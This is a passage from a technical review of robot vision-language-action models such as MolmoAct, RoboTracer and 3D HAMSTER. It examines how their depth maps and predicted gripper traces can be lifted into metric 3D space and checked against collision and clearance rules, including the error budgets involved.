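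Here **d**<sub><i</sub> means the depth tokens before the *i*-th, and the trace and action notation works the same way. The first product runs over 102 tokens, including the two markers. Each depth token can depend on the image, the instruction and the earlier depth tokens. Each trace point can also depend on the finished depth map, and each action token can depend on everything before it.

Lee and colleagues overstate the effect of this conditioning when they write that it ensures that the actions are grounded in the depth map and the planned path. If the probability of moving left is 0.9 whether the trace goes left or right, the formula still holds, but the trace has no influence on the direction of movement.

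A user can draw a trace for MolmoAct to follow. The software overlays the line on the camera image, and the model predicts the action from the marked image without writing its own depth map or trace. Lee and colleagues trained this mode separately, on as many pre-training examples as they used for the three-step sequence. Drawing a correction therefore switches the model to this mode instead of editing its existing plan. In this mode, the arm often follows the line across the image but drifts towards or away from the camera.

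### How the training labels were made

Robot recordings contain images and motor commands but no depth tokens or traces, so Lee and colleagues had to generate both.

MolmoAct's developers produced its training depth maps with Depth Anything V2, a network that estimates depth from a single colour image. They ran it on frames from three public robot datasets and trained the compressing network on 10 million of the resulting maps, mostly to obtain the codebook. MolmoAct then learned to predict the compressed version of each frame's map, which is 100 tokens long, from the colour image. No sensor measured distance at any stage, so MolmoAct's depth maps are predictions of another network's estimates.

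MolmoAct used Molmo, the VLM it grew out of, to produce the target traces. Molmo received every frame of a recording with the prompt "point to the robot gripper", with separate prompts for the left and right grippers on two-armed robots. Joining the answers gave the gripper's path through the whole episode, from which the target points for each frame were sampled.

This labelling method needs no camera calibration, unlike the projection that Gu and colleagues used for RT-Trajectory, so it works on almost any robot video. However, it leaves some uncertainty about what a point marks. The prompt doesn't specify a part of the gripper, which may be several centimetres across, so the VLM can mark the fingertips in one frame and the wrist in another. None of the points marks the forearm or the object in the gripper. A clearance check has to add the size of the gripper and its load to the path, even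 though the path's exact position on the gripper is unknown.

Lee and colleagues labelled only the views from cameras beside the robot in the household recordings they collected themselves. A camera on the wrist gave the model extra information but had no depth map or trace of its own. They acknowledge that the predicted trace gets worse when the arm blocks the side camera's view of the gripper. The trace format cannot mark a point as hidden or outside the picture, so a checker receives ordinary-looking coordinates even for those points.

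### Relative depth, and only of the present scene

A checker needs to know whether the depth map is in metres. The standard Depth Anything V2 models output relative depth, which orders surfaces from near to far without a unit, while separately trained versions output metric depth. Lee and colleagues name the estimator but mention neither a metric version nor a unit. The same is true of Fang and colleagues, who reuse the depth codes in MolmoAct2. A checker should therefore treat the depth as relative unless someone calibrates it. A relative map can show that the laptop is closer to the camera than the dish rack, but not whether the gap between them is 10 cm or 50 cm.

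The depth map would still lack fine detail even with metric labels. Each cell of the grid covers 64 by 48 pixels of the kitchen image, or about 11 by 8 cm at a distance of 1 m. A hand resting on the table might fill one or two cells, and each cell can hold only one of 128 patterns. Lee and colleagues say that fine manipulation needs higher resolution.

A bigger problem is that the depth map describes the scene as it is now, while the trace describes where the gripper will go. Where the trace crosses the laptop, the map gives the depth of the laptop, not of the gripper that will later pass over it. Making the path three-dimensional by looking up each trace point in the depth map would therefore lay the whole path on the surfaces below, as if the robot planned to drag the mug across the keyboard. The looked-up depths are reasonable where the gripper touches something, such as the mug's handle.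 Between those points of contact, the check would find no clearance for any path that crosses the laptop in the image, even one half a metre above it.

A checker that needs distances should take them from a sensor. In Lee and colleagues' real-world tests, the front camera was an Intel RealSense D435, which can measure depth, though MolmoAct uses only its colour image. Measured depth is in metres, but it still describes surfaces, not the gripper's future position.

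The model's own depth map is useful instead as a sign of what the model has perceived. If the sensor shows a hand on the table and the decoded map shows a bare surface, the model may have missed the hand, and stopping the robot would be sensible. But a correct depth map doesn't show that the planned motion is safe, because the model can represent the hand correctly and still move the robot into it.

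### What happens between the trace points

The trace points are evenly spaced in time, not in distance. One of the training examples, for placing an apple in a bottom drawer, has these points:

(156, 62), (161, 146), (148, 202), (140, 212), (138, 211)

The gaps between consecutive points in the trace are about 84, 58, 13 and 2 grid steps. Each gap covers the same length of time, so the gripper moves quickly at first and has almost stopped by the end. A checker can read the relative pace from the trace, but not the actual speed, because it doesn't know how long one interval lasts. In the recordings, the interval is a quarter of the time left in the episode. At run time nobody knows when the episode will end, so the spacing reflects the model's implicit estimate of the time left.

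A shorter trace is more informative about the time remaining, because the labelling rule gives a training trace fewer than five points only when fewer than four frames remain after the current one. In training, a three-point trace means that two frames remain. If the model has learned this pattern, a trace that shrinks to three points suggests that the model predicts the task is about to finish.

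The time between points also limits what the trace can rule out. The household recordings by Lee and colleagues last 112 steps on average. At 15 steps per second, the rate for their home scenes, that is about 7.5 seconds, and a five-point trace made at the start has intervals of nearly 1.9 seconds. The gripper can do a lot in 1.9 seconds. If two neighbouring points are a distance *s* apart in space, the interval lasts Δ*t*, and the gripper's top speed is *v*, the farthest it can stray from the straight line between them is

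*h* = ½ √( (*v* Δ*t*)² − *s*² )

With *s* = 0.20 m, *v* = 0.25 m/s and Δ*t* = 1.87 s, *h* is about 21 cm. A normal movement would rarely stray that far, but a gripper lifting a mug over something could easily leave the line by 10 cm. Sampling at equal time intervals has no set tolerance for such deviations, so a detour that begins and ends between two samples is missing from the label. HAMSTER's paths are safer in this respect because their thinning step works to a set tolerance.

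The uncertainty shrinks as the task goes on. With 20 steps left, the points are five steps apart, or a third of a second at the same rate. A path that looks safe at the start is therefore provisional, and later traces are more reliable for the part of the movement they cover.

### How well MolmoAct works

On the simulated LIBERO tasks, MolmoAct succeeded in 86.6% of trials. OpenVLA reached 76.5%, and π<sub>0</sub>-FAST, another VLA that outputs actions without a spatial plan, reached 85.5%. MolmoAct's lead over π<sub>0</sub>-FAST came from the long tasks, where it succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 60.2% for π<sub>0</sub>-FAST. π<sub>0</sub>-FAST did better on the other three groups of tasks. In SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates real robot setups, MolmoAct reached 70.5% without task-specific fine-tuning, about level with the strongest alternative.

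In tests on real Franka arms that gave credit for partial progress, MolmoAct scored 10 percentage points higher than π<sub>0</sub>-FAST with one arm and 22.7 points higher with two. In a separate test with reworded instructions, moved objects, distractors and unfamiliar objects, it led by an average of 23.3 points.

The comparisons don't isolate the plan's contribution to this, even on long tasks, where a contribution seems most plausible, because the models also differ in their training data and underlying VLMs. Lee and colleagues list six questions for their experiments, and none is about how MolmoAct would do without its depth map or its trace.

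### The time it takes to write a plan

A language model needs one pass through the network for each token it writes, so MolmoAct makes over a hundred passes for the depth map before it starts the trace. Lee and colleagues found that their model ran slower than the control rate of its training recordings. They attributed this partly to the extra tokens and partly to communication between the server and the robot.

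In MolmoAct2, Fang and colleagues argue that writing a dense plan at every step repeats nearly the same computation, since most of a scene stays still from one moment to the next. Their standard model writes no plan. It combines a VLM of about 4 billion parameters with a much smaller action network, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a whole action chunk in ten steps. The reasoning variant, MolmoAct2-Think, writes a depth map first and lets the action network use it.

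Fang and colleagues measured both on a single H100, a data-centre GPU, with chunks of ten actions. They report actions per second, which convert to the following times per chunk:

| Inference method | MolmoAct2, no depth map | MolmoAct2-Think, with depth map |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 0.43 s | 1.24 s |
| Reusing stored intermediate results | 0.37 s | 1.03 s |
| Also replaying recorded GPU operations | 0.18 s | 0.79 s |
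| Same optimizations, but actions written as tokens | 0.71 s | 1.47 s |

With the fastest method, the standard model produces 55.79 actions per second and Think produces 12.71. The depth map adds about 0.6 seconds to each ten-action chunk. A chunk lasts one second on LIBERO, so Think computes for about 0.8 seconds to produce one second of movement. In that time, a hand moving at half a metre per second travels about 40 cm, so the plan may be out of date by the time anyone can check it.

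Fang and colleagues point out that the faster figure, 56 Hz, is an average over whole chunks. Even at that rate, the robot can't respond to a bump or a person until the current chunk ends.

### Updating only the cells that changed

Think saves time by keeping old depth tokens where it can. At the start of a task it writes all 100. After that, each update goes as follows:

1. The software shrinks the current camera image to 320 by 320 pixels and divides it into the same 10 by 10 grid.
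2. It compares each patch with the same patch in the previous image, using cosine similarity.
3. If the similarity is below 0.996, the model writes a new depth token for that cell.
4. Otherwise it feeds the stored token back in, which is faster than generating one.
5. It saves the completed map and the current image for the next round.

Cosine similarity treats the colour values of the two patches as lists **x** and **y** and computes **x** · **y** / (|**x**| |**y**|), which is 1 when one list is a multiple of the other. The measure takes little compute, but it has two weaknesses that matter if someone uses the map for safety.

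The similarity measure ignores overall brightness. An even white patch and an even dark grey patch have a similarity of 1, since each patch's list of values is a multiple of the other's. If the software compares raw colour values, a grey sleeve sliding over a white tabletop would change the cells along the sleeve's edge, but a cell that the sleeve covers completely between two images could keep the table's depth. Texture and shadows would usually prevent this.

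The comparison also uses only the previous image. A change slow enough to keep the score above 0.996 at every round never triggers an update, however large the total change becomes. A checker that reads the depth map should distinguish fresh cells from those the model has carried forward, and forcing a full rewrite every so often would be sensible.

Planning time also varies with the scene. Few cells change while the arm moves over an empty table, but if someone walks into view, many change at once and the model has to write more tokens. Planning therefore takes longest when the surroundings are least predictable. The published timings compare Think with a model that writes no depth map, so they show how much time the map adds but not how much is saved by reusing old tokens.

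### Whether the depth map is worth it

On LIBERO, standard MolmoAct2 succeeded in 97.2% of trials and Think in 98.1%. The gain was largest on the long tasks, where success rose from 93.2% to 95.4%. The overall improvement is small, at 18 fewer failures over 2,000 trials per model. Fang and colleagues call it real and not noise, and they may be right, but two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about 6% of the time.

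The standard MolmoAct2 writes no spatial plan, yet it scores 10.6 points higher than the original MolmoAct, which does. A policy can therefore do very well on these tasks without a plan that anyone can inspect. The comparison doesn't show that planning hurts, because the VLM, the training data and the way of producing actions also changed. Still, developers who care only about success and speed now have little reason to include such a plan.

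The way Fang and colleagues trained Think also affects how closely its actions depend on the depth map. They made three choices during fine-tuning:

- Half of the examples asked for an action with no depth map.
- In the others, they replaced a random 10% of the depth tokens given to the model with arbitrary ones.
- Each layer of the action network got a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 that scales how strongly the depth tokens reach it.

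The gate in layer *l* is *g*<sub>l</sub> = σ(**w**<sub>l</sub> · **c**<sub>l</sub> + *b*<sub>l</sub>), where **c**<sub>l</sub> summarizes the rest of the input, **w**<sub>l</sub> and *b*<sub>l</sub> are learned, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training starts with *b*<sub>l</sub> = −4, which on its own gives a gate of about 0.018, so the action network almost ignores the depth map at first. Training then increases the gate only as far as that helps. Without these three choices, the success rate fell from 98.1% to 97.5%.

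This is sensible engineering, because the model's depth maps contain errors and the robot shouldn't fail whenever one cell is wrong. But if a policy copes well with a wrong depth map, its actions may barely change when the map changes, so the training that makes Think robust probably also makes its depth map a weaker guide to what the robot will do.

### What MolmoAct2 leaves for a checker

Neither MolmoAct2 nor Think produces visual traces by default. The prompts that Fang and colleagues describe ask for an action, a depth map, or a depth map followed by an action. Think kept the depth map from MolmoAct's plan but dropped the trace, which was five pairs of numbers and took far fewer tokens. The trace was also the more useful output for someone who wants to know where the gripper is going.

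The standard model gives users no spatial plan to check. This includes the version tested on a Franka arm with unfamiliar objects and camera positions, which had an average score of 87.1% on five tasks. With Think, users can inspect the depth map for signs that the model has misread the scene, which may help explain a failure afterwards.

The action chunk is still available, and on several robots it contains more information than a trace. The MolmoAct2 versions for two-armed YAM robots and for the Franka arm output joint angles, from which a program can compute metric positions for every part of the arm, including the elbow. These positions are better evidence about the next second than a few image points. But the next chunk may not continue smoothly from this one, because Fang and colleagues trained the model on each chunk independently. A checker of MolmoAct could see at the start that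 the mug was heading for the laptop, while a checker of MolmoAct2 might not find out until a second before the mug got there.

### A trace used only in training

SeeTraceAct shows how a path can improve a policy without becoming part of its output. The robot watches one video of a person or another robot doing an unfamiliar task, and must then do the task itself. This kind of model has difficulty with precise targets, such as the button on a coffee machine, and predicting a path is meant to focus it on the right spot.

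The network reads the camera images, the instruction and the video, followed by a few extra learned inputs called query tokens. By the last layer, the internal values at those query tokens form what *SeeTraceAct* calls a visual latent plan. During training, a small decoder turns this latent plan into future gripper positions in each fixed camera's image, while the action network uses the latent plan, the rest of the VLM's output and the robot's joint readings to predict an action chunk. The training loss adds two terms:

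*L* = *L*<sub>action</sub> + λ *L*<sub>trace</sub>

*L*<sub>action</sub> measures the error in the predicted actions, *L*<sub>trace</sub> measures the error in the predicted path, and λ sets the weight of the path error. After training, the researchers remove the decoder.

The trace has two features that would be useful for checking a plan. Its points are a fixed number of time steps apart, so their timing is known, unlike that of MolmoAct's points. The decoder also predicts whether the gripper will be in the image at each point. Without this prediction, the model had to learn coordinates even when the gripper was outside the image, and its success rate fell from 11.2% to 8.6%, below the 9.3% it reached without trace training.

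These success rates are averages over difficult simulated tasks that the policy had never trained on, and differences of one or two points are partly noise. On a real Franka arm, the full method succeeded 42.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for the best competing method. The researchers also tried traces with metric depth, which would be more useful to a checker, but the success rate in simulation was 9.7%. They suspect that paths in several camera views already determine the 3D position, so depth adds little and makes the prediction task harder.

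### Why a trace beside the action is only a readout

Someone could keep SeeTraceAct's decoder and display its path while the robot works. This would add little delay, and the path might often be right. But the path would be only a readout of the network's internal state. It wouldn't feed into the action, so redrawing it wouldn't change how the arm moves.

The decoder and the action network both start from the latent plan, but their outputs can disagree because they can use different parts of it. The action network also receives image features and joint readings that bypass the latent plan, and it could rely mostly on those. In training, one term of the loss compares the path with the recording and the other compares the action with the recording, so neither directly penalizes a mismatch between the path and the action. The two will tend to match in familiar scenes because both imitate the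 same recorded movement. In an unfamiliar scene, where a check matters most, the path could go around the laptop while the action goes across it.

TrAct (2026) and JAMB, the two-armed system by Xiao and colleagues, generate point tracks and actions jointly. Because JAMB's tracks and actions influence each other, they should be more likely to agree than tracks and actions decoded separately from a latent plan. But the model can still compute actions from the camera images without relying on the tracks. A checker can veto an action chunk if its tracks look dangerous, provided that tests have shown the tracks to match what the robot does.

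Changing MolmoAct's trace can change its action, which is impossible in SeeTraceAct. But MolmoAct's training also compares the trace and the action separately with the recording, not with each other.

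## Turning image points into metric positions

HAMSTER's path, MolmoAct's trace and a hand-drawn sketch all give positions on a camera image. A 10 cm rule doesn't correspond to a fixed number of pixels. In the kitchen image, 10 cm spans 86 pixels at a distance of 0.70 m but only 55 at 1.10 m. Each pixel corresponds to a line of possible positions in space, so a checker has to choose one position on that line before it can measure anything in centimetres.

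### The lifting formula

Lifting runs the pinhole projection backwards. For a point at pixel (*u*, *v*) and depth *d*, the position in the camera's coordinates is

*X* = (*u* − *c*<sub>x</sub>) · *d* / *f*,  *Y* = (*v* − *c*<sub>y</sub>) · *d* / *f*,  *Z* = *d*

If the plan's coordinates aren't in pixels, a checker first converts them. The focal length *f* and the image centre come from the camera's calibration. The depth has to be in metres, which rules out MolmoAct's depth tokens unless someone has calibrated them. It also has to be measured along the direction the camera faces. Some depth maps instead store the straight-line distance from the camera to the point, which is 20% greater in the corners of the kitchen image.

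The next step uses the camera's pose to convert the point from camera coordinates to robot coordinates. If **R** and **t** convert robot coordinates to camera coordinates, as in the projection described earlier, a lifted point **q** = (*X*, *Y*, *Z*) becomes **R**<sup>−1</sup>(**q** − **t**). Many programs instead store **R** and **t** for the opposite conversion, from camera to robot, in which case the point becomes **Rq** + **t**. Mixing up the two conventions gives positions that look plausible but are wrong.

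### Reading the depth of the wrong surface

Take a waypoint at pixel (440, 180), with a focal length of 600 pixels and an image centre of (320, 240). The gripper will be 0.70 m from the camera when it gets there, but the wall behind that pixel is 1.10 m away. The formula gives these positions, in metres:

- at the gripper's depth: (120 × 0.70 / 600, −60 × 0.70 / 600, 0.70) = (0.14, −0.07, 0.70)
- at the wall's depth: (120 × 1.10 / 600, −60 × 1.10 / 600, 1.10) = (0.22, −0.11, 1.10)

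The negative *Y* means the point is above the centre of the image. The two positions differ by 0.08, 0.04 and 0.40 m along the three axes, or about 0.41 m in a straight line. A checker that uses the wall's depth would reject this waypoint for touching the wall. It would also place the gripper about 40 cm from where it will be, so it could easily miss a hand right beside the real position.

One horizontal step of MolmoAct's 256-point grid is 2.9 mm at 0.70 m. The depth error is about 140 times larger, so finer image coordinates would barely improve the check.

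Scene depth still gives an upper limit on the gripper's distance. If the gripper stays visible to the camera, it must be in front of the wall, between the lens and 1.10 m. A cautious checker could test that whole stretch and reject the waypoint if any part comes too close to an obstacle, though it would reject many harmless paths. Scene depth is also correct when the tool stays on a surface. *Minimalist Compliance Control* (2026) uses it without trouble to lift waypoints for robots that wipe and draw.

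Where a 2D path crosses open space, lifting it into 3D can make it cling to the scene like paint, which Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) call a "graffiti effect" in *3D HAMSTER*. This can hurt the robot's performance as well as the check. In undisturbed trials on Colosseum, a set of simulated tasks, a controller that works on point clouds succeeded 53.8% of the time with no path, 49.5% with a lifted 2D path and 62.9% with a path that had its own depth.

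### RoboTracer: a depth for every point

One remedy is to have the planner predict the gripper's depth along with its image position. RoboTracer, a VLM introduced by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Spatial Trace with Reasoning in Vision-Language Models for Robotics*, does this by writing 6 to 12 points as (*u*, *v*, *d*), with *d* in metres. The lifting formula then converts these points to 3D positions, so the model doesn't have to learn how each camera works. Dropping *d* also turns the training examples into ordinary 2D traces, which makes it easy to mix in existing 2D data. A version that wrote *X*, *Y* and *Z* directly did about equally well on the team's 3D benchmark, solving 30 of 100 scenes compared with 31 for the (*u*, *v*, *d*) version, but its 2D traces were clearly worse.

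Absolute size is hard to judge from one colour image, since a doll's kitchen photographed up close can look like a real one. RoboTracer therefore has a scale decoder. The model produces a special scale token, and a small network turns the internal values at that token into one number, the ratio between the predicted scene and the real one. Training adds the term

0.1 · (log *ŝ* − log *s*\*)<sup>2</sup>

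to the usual language-model loss, where *ŝ* is the predicted ratio and *s*\* the true one. Because of the logarithms, a guess twice too large costs the same as one twice too small. Leaving this term out lowered the benchmark score from 31 to 24. RoboTracer can also take measured depth and the camera's intrinsics as extra input when they are available.

Zhou and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers and is trained to favour the higher-scoring ones. Part of each answer's score comes from process rewards for the steps before the final trace, such as locating the second cup from the left or stating its height. These rewards raised the benchmark score from 33 to 39.

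The scoring is lenient about distance, though. A depth gets full credit in a process reward if it is within 30% of the truth, so at 0.70 m anything from 0.49 m to 0.91 m qualifies. The score for the ends of the trace divides depths by the largest depth in the scene and squares the error, so in a scene 3 m deep, a 30 cm error at one end lowers that end's score only from 1 to 0.99. This training should get rid of wildly wrong depths, but it rewards a 5 cm error barely more than a 15 cm one.

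### How TraceSpatial-Bench counts a collision

The team's benchmark, TraceSpatial-Bench, has 100 images of cluttered indoor scenes with known 3D geometry. Each comes with an instruction to move an object, and a trace passes if it meets three conditions:

1. Its first point is within 20 cm of the object.
2. At least one of its last three points is within 20 cm of the box marking the destination.
3. When a program moves the object's points along the trace, no more than 20% of them run into occupied space.

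The last condition is lenient by safety standards. A trace can push up to a fifth of a mug through a laptop screen and still count as collision-free. The test also moves only the object, so it can't detect a gripper or forearm hitting something. A high score shows that a model handles 3D space reasonably well, but a trace that passes could still badly break a 10 cm rule.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, where several of RoboTracer's developers work, used the same kind of points in a larger general model. *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026) describes this 8-billion-parameter VLM, which predicts metric traces from a single colour image. Its developers criticise models that output only pixel coordinates for "metric blindness". They trained theirs first on pointing, planning and qualitative spatial questions, and then on metric coordinates, distances and a separate task of judging a robot's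 progress on a task.

The scores below are percentages on the original 100 scenes.

| Model | Input | Start correct | End correct | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Colour image | 9 | 16 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Colour image | 19 | 25 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Colour image | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| RoboTracer, 2 billion parameters | Colour image | 73 | 55 | 39 |
| RoboTracer, 2 billion parameters | Colour image, depth and intrinsics | 78 | 61 | 45 |
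| RoboBrain 2.5, NVIDIA run | Colour image | 83 | 63 | 44 |
| RoboBrain 2.5, Moore Threads run | Colour image | 80 | 65 | 36 |

An 8-billion-parameter RoboTracer reached 54% from colour images alone, and 57% on an expanded set of 800 scenes. Newer versions of the general-purpose models in the table may do better. The two RoboBrain runs differ by eight scenes out of 100, which could easily be chance, so smaller gaps between models mean very little.

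Zhou and colleagues also compared RoboTracer with a pair of models trained on the same data, one predicting the 2D trace and the other adding depths afterwards. RoboTracer solved 39% of scenes, while the pair solved 31%. This suggests that predicting the path and its depth together helps.

On a real arm, they took depth from a camera where the gripper grasps or places something, because there is a surface to measure, and kept the model's prediction for points in mid-air. Even so, the robot succeeded in only 30% of attempts at watering flowers with the can 1 to 5 cm above each one. A checker can sensibly combine measured and predicted depth in the same way. They also corrected traces to satisfy physical constraints before the robot moved, so a check on that system should use the corrected path.

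### 3D HAMSTER: measured depth as an input

RoboBrain 2.5 estimates depth from colour images alone. Hwang and colleagues argue that this isn't reliable enough, so they also give their planner a measured depth map. A separate depth encoder turns the map into tokens, which the model combines with tokens from the colour image. The planner then writes its path as text, with image coordinates from 0 to 1000 and depths in metres.

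The text contains only a few depth values per example, which gives training little to work with. The researchers therefore added a second task, in which a small decoder has to rebuild the whole depth map from the depth tokens. The total loss is

*L* = *L*<sub>text</sub> + 0.1 · |*D* − *D̂*|

where *L*<sub>text</sub> is the usual error in the written answer, *D* the depth map given to the model and *D̂* the rebuilt one. The second term is meant to stop fine-tuning from wearing away the geometry in the tokens. It says nothing directly about waypoints in open space.

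More than four-fifths of the training examples with depth came from collections with depth maps estimated by another network, MoGe-2. The planner therefore learned metric distance partly from estimates, even though it uses a depth sensor when it runs.

#### Accuracy in centimetres

To measure accuracy, Hwang and colleagues built DroidSpatial-Bench from 148 pick-and-place recordings in DROID, a large public collection of robot demonstrations. A prediction counts as correct if it is within a set distance of where the gripper grasped or released the object.

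| Model | Input | Grasp within 5 cm | Release within 5 cm | Both within 5 cm | Both within 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Colour | 6.8% | 29.7% | 2.7% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Colour | 29.1% | 44.0% | 16.2% | 29.7% |
| RoboBrain 2.5 | Colour | 61.5% | 58.1% | 39.2% | 60.1% |
| 3D HAMSTER, no depth input | Colour | 50.0% | 50.0% | 27.7% | 50.0% |
| 3D HAMSTER, depth encoder only | Colour and depth | 62.8% | 62.2% | 42.6% | 62.8% |
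| 3D HAMSTER, full version | Colour and depth | 63.5% | 66.2% | 41.9% | 65.5% |

The depth encoder made the largest difference once the model had learned to write 3D paths. The rebuilding task mainly improved release-point accuracy at the looser tolerance, from 75.0% to 82.4%. At 5 cm, the full version led RoboBrain 2.5 by only four recordings.

These are the best results in the table, yet more than half of the paths had at least one end more than 5 cm off. The benchmark also leaves out the points between the ends, which matter most for clearance. Grasp and release points usually lie close to a surface, so their depth is easier to determine than that of the points between them.

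Some of the errors may come from the recorded camera poses. *Unify Robot Actions in Camera Frame* (2025) compared re-estimated poses with recorded ones in 14 DROID scenes and found an average difference of 4.4 cm and 3.9°. Sometimes the recorded pose was the inaccurate one. If the benchmark relies on recorded poses, a 5 cm tolerance is barely larger than the possible error in its reference answers.

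#### Results on robots

For control, the researchers lifted each waypoint into 3D and added it to the scene's point cloud as a coloured point. The controller, an existing network called 3DFA, therefore received the path and the scene in the same coordinates. A checker can test the same positions that the controller receives.

On 11 Colosseum tasks, averaged over changes to lighting, textures, camera position and so on, the controller succeeded 44.8% of the time with 3D paths, 38.8% with lifted 2D paths from HAMSTER and 36.6% without a path. The gap between 3D and 2D paths was largest when the lighting changed, at 15.6 percentage points. When everything changed at once, the controller succeeded only 7.2% of the time with either kind of path, probably because the planner could no longer find the right object.

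A real Franka arm showed a similar pattern in scores that included partial credit for unfinished tasks. It scored 80% with 3D paths and 60% with 2D paths for pressing buttons, 68% and 45% for pouring, and 62% and 46% for picking and placing. Pouring depends heavily on height, so its large gap makes sense. In new spatial arrangements, some with objects at unfamiliar heights, button pressing scored 50% with 3D paths and 20% with 2D paths.

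### Using two cameras instead

A second camera can determine a waypoint's position without any depth value, even when the waypoint is in mid-air. *3DWay* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLM to mark each waypoint in two images at once. Each mark defines a line in space, and the waypoint is where the two lines meet or pass closest to each other.

The marks in the two images have to refer to the same 3D point. On unfamiliar simulated tasks, the robot succeeded 64% of the time when the model had learned to mark both images together, and 22% when it handled each image separately. Both cameras also need accurate calibration.

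If the two lines miss each other by 5 cm, at least one mark or camera pose must be wrong, and a checker can reject the waypoint. A small gap is weaker evidence that the marks and poses are right, because two wrong marks can still produce lines that cross.

### An error budget for a waypoint

Even with a depth for every point, the check has several sources of error, and the safety margin has to cover their combined size.

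#### Calibration

An error in the camera's pose shifts every lifted point. *RoboCulture* (2025) gives a bound with two parts: a shift adds a constant amount, and a rotation adds an amount that grows with distance from the camera. For a small rotation error θ in radians, a shift error *e* and a point at distance *r*, the total is at most about

*e* + θ · *r*

The example waypoint is 0.72 m from the lens, so a rotation error of half a degree would move it by about 6 mm. Adding the 3.35 mm shift error that *PlaneHEC* (2025) reports after careful calibration gives a total of about 1 cm. Methods that need no printed calibration target are quicker but less accurate. *AnchorHEC* (2026), for example, reports shift errors of 1.6 to 1.8 cm for fixed cameras. If the errors were as large as the DROID discrepancies, 4.4 cm of shift and 3.9° of rotation, the total would be about 9 cm.

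A checker that compares a waypoint and an obstacle in the same camera's coordinates will miss this error, because a wrong pose doesn't change the distance between them. But the robot uses the pose to convert the waypoint into its own coordinates, so the gripper ends up in the wrong place relative to the obstacle.

Good task performance doesn't show that a robot's calibration is accurate enough for a distance check either. When *VersaCamVLA* (2026) added random pose errors with a standard deviation of 20 mm and 2° per axis to a policy's input, the policy's success rate in simulation fell only from 52.56% to 52.13%.

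#### Depth of the obstacles

Depth sensors are usually accurate enough at close range. In *Comparing Commercial Depth Sensor Accuracy for Medical Applications* (2026), a RealSense D405 had a mean error on animal tissue of 3.28 mm at 33 cm and 5.45 mm at 50 cm. Errors grow with distance. *Empirical Comparison of Four Stereoscopic Depth Sensing Cameras for Robotics Applications* (2025) found errors of up to about 5.5 cm for a RealSense D435 in tests at distances up to 4 m.

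Average depth error can hide the worst failures because it leaves out pixels where the sensor returned nothing, as often happens with glass. According to *MIR-Depth* (2026), some programs that fill these gaps use readings of the background seen through the glass, and grasps planned from the result collided with the table. A checker should therefore treat missing depth as unknown space, not empty space.

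Depth estimated from a single colour image is much less accurate, mostly because the overall scale is wrong. In one set of results in *What the Averages Hide* (2026), mean relative errors ranged from 9% to 33%, or 6 to 23 cm at 0.70 m. The best model received the camera's intrinsics, which often help. A fixed correction doesn't transfer well between robots. To correct the scale of one network's output, *FlowBench* (2026) divides it by 1.95 for one robot dataset and by 0.61 for another. Fine-tuning can help a great deal. In *EgoDepth-Bench*, Gao, Wei and colleagues (2026) used it to cut one model's relative error in unfamiliar places from 71% to 9%, which is still 6 cm at 0.70 m.

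#### Adding up the terms

The table applies these figures to the example waypoint. For the planner, it allows 10 cm, the looser tolerance in DroidSpatial-Bench.

| Source of error | Careful setup | Rough setup |
|---|---|---|
| 256-point grid | 0.2 cm | 0.2 cm |
| Camera pose | 1 cm | 9 cm |
| Obstacle depth | 1 cm, from a sensor | 6 cm or more, from a colour image |
| Waypoint prediction | 10 cm | 10 cm |
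| Sum | about 12 cm | 25 cm or more |

To keep a real clearance of 10 cm, a checker should require about 22 cm in the plan for the careful setup and at least 35 cm for the rough one. Adding the error terms is cautious, since the errors rarely all point the same way. If they are independent, the square root of the sum of their squares is a fairer estimate of the total error. In the careful setup, that total is still 10 cm because the prediction error is much larger than the other terms, so better calibration would hardly help.

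The 10 cm allowance doesn't cover every case either. In Hwang and colleagues' results, about one grasp point in five and one release point in six were off by more than that. No reasonable margin can cover a 41 cm error caused by reading the wall's depth, so a checker has to prevent that error.

Whether the error budget should include prediction error depends on the controller. A motion planner that follows the waypoints without adjusting them will take the gripper to the position the checker tested, even if that position is wrong for the task. Prediction error can then be left out, and the careful setup needs a margin of only 2 or 3 cm plus the arm's tracking error. A learned controller may correct a misplaced waypoint by reaching for the mug instead, which takes the gripper somewhere the checker never tested, so the margin has to cover prediction error as well.

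A program can test part of the budget on every run with almost no extra work. It can project the gripper's current position, known from the joint readings, into the image and compare it with the first point of a trace that starts there. A gap of 60 pixels, or 7 cm at 0.70 m, would suggest that someone has bumped the camera or that the model has misplaced the gripper. A good match doesn't guarantee that the rest of the path is accurate. In 3D HAMSTER's results, the share of paths with both ends within 5 cm is almost exactly the product of the separate shares for each end (0.635 × 0.662 = 0.42), so an accurate grasp point is very weak evidence that the release point is accurate too.

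## Checking a plan against collision and distance rules

Once a path is in metres, a program can test whether it runs into anything. The procedure has five steps:

1. Build a model of the obstacles.
2. Enlarge each obstacle by the robot's size, the error margin and any clearance that the rule requires.
3. Test every segment of the path, not only the waypoints.
4. Test the rest of the arm and the object it carries.
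5. Accept the plan, reject it, or reject it and ask for a new one.

The geometry is simple and quick to compute. Most of the difficulty comes from missing information, such as how the elbow will move or how fast the gripper will travel.

### The obstacle model

The model usually starts from a depth camera. The lifting formula turns each pixel with a valid depth into a 3D point. Scene depth is the right depth to use because the checker needs the position of the surface itself. The checker can keep the points as a cloud, fit simple shapes such as spheres and boxes around them, or fill in an occupancy map, a grid that labels each cell as occupied, free or unknown. Simple shapes also cover the far sides of objects, which the camera can't see. An occupancy map handles clutter better and lets the checker treat unseen space differently from empty space.

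The camera also sees the robot, so a checker has to locate the arm from the joint readings and remove its points. Otherwise, every plan will appear to start in a collision. A mug is an obstacle until the gripper picks it up, and from then on the checker should treat it as part of the robot.

### A path past a glass

Suppose a gripper moves in a straight line from **a** = (0.14, −0.07, 0.70) to **b** = (−0.10, −0.07, 0.70), in metres in the camera's coordinates. The obstacle model represents a glass as a sphere of radius 0.04 centred at **g** = (0.02, −0.05, 0.72), and a sphere of radius 0.05 represents the gripper.

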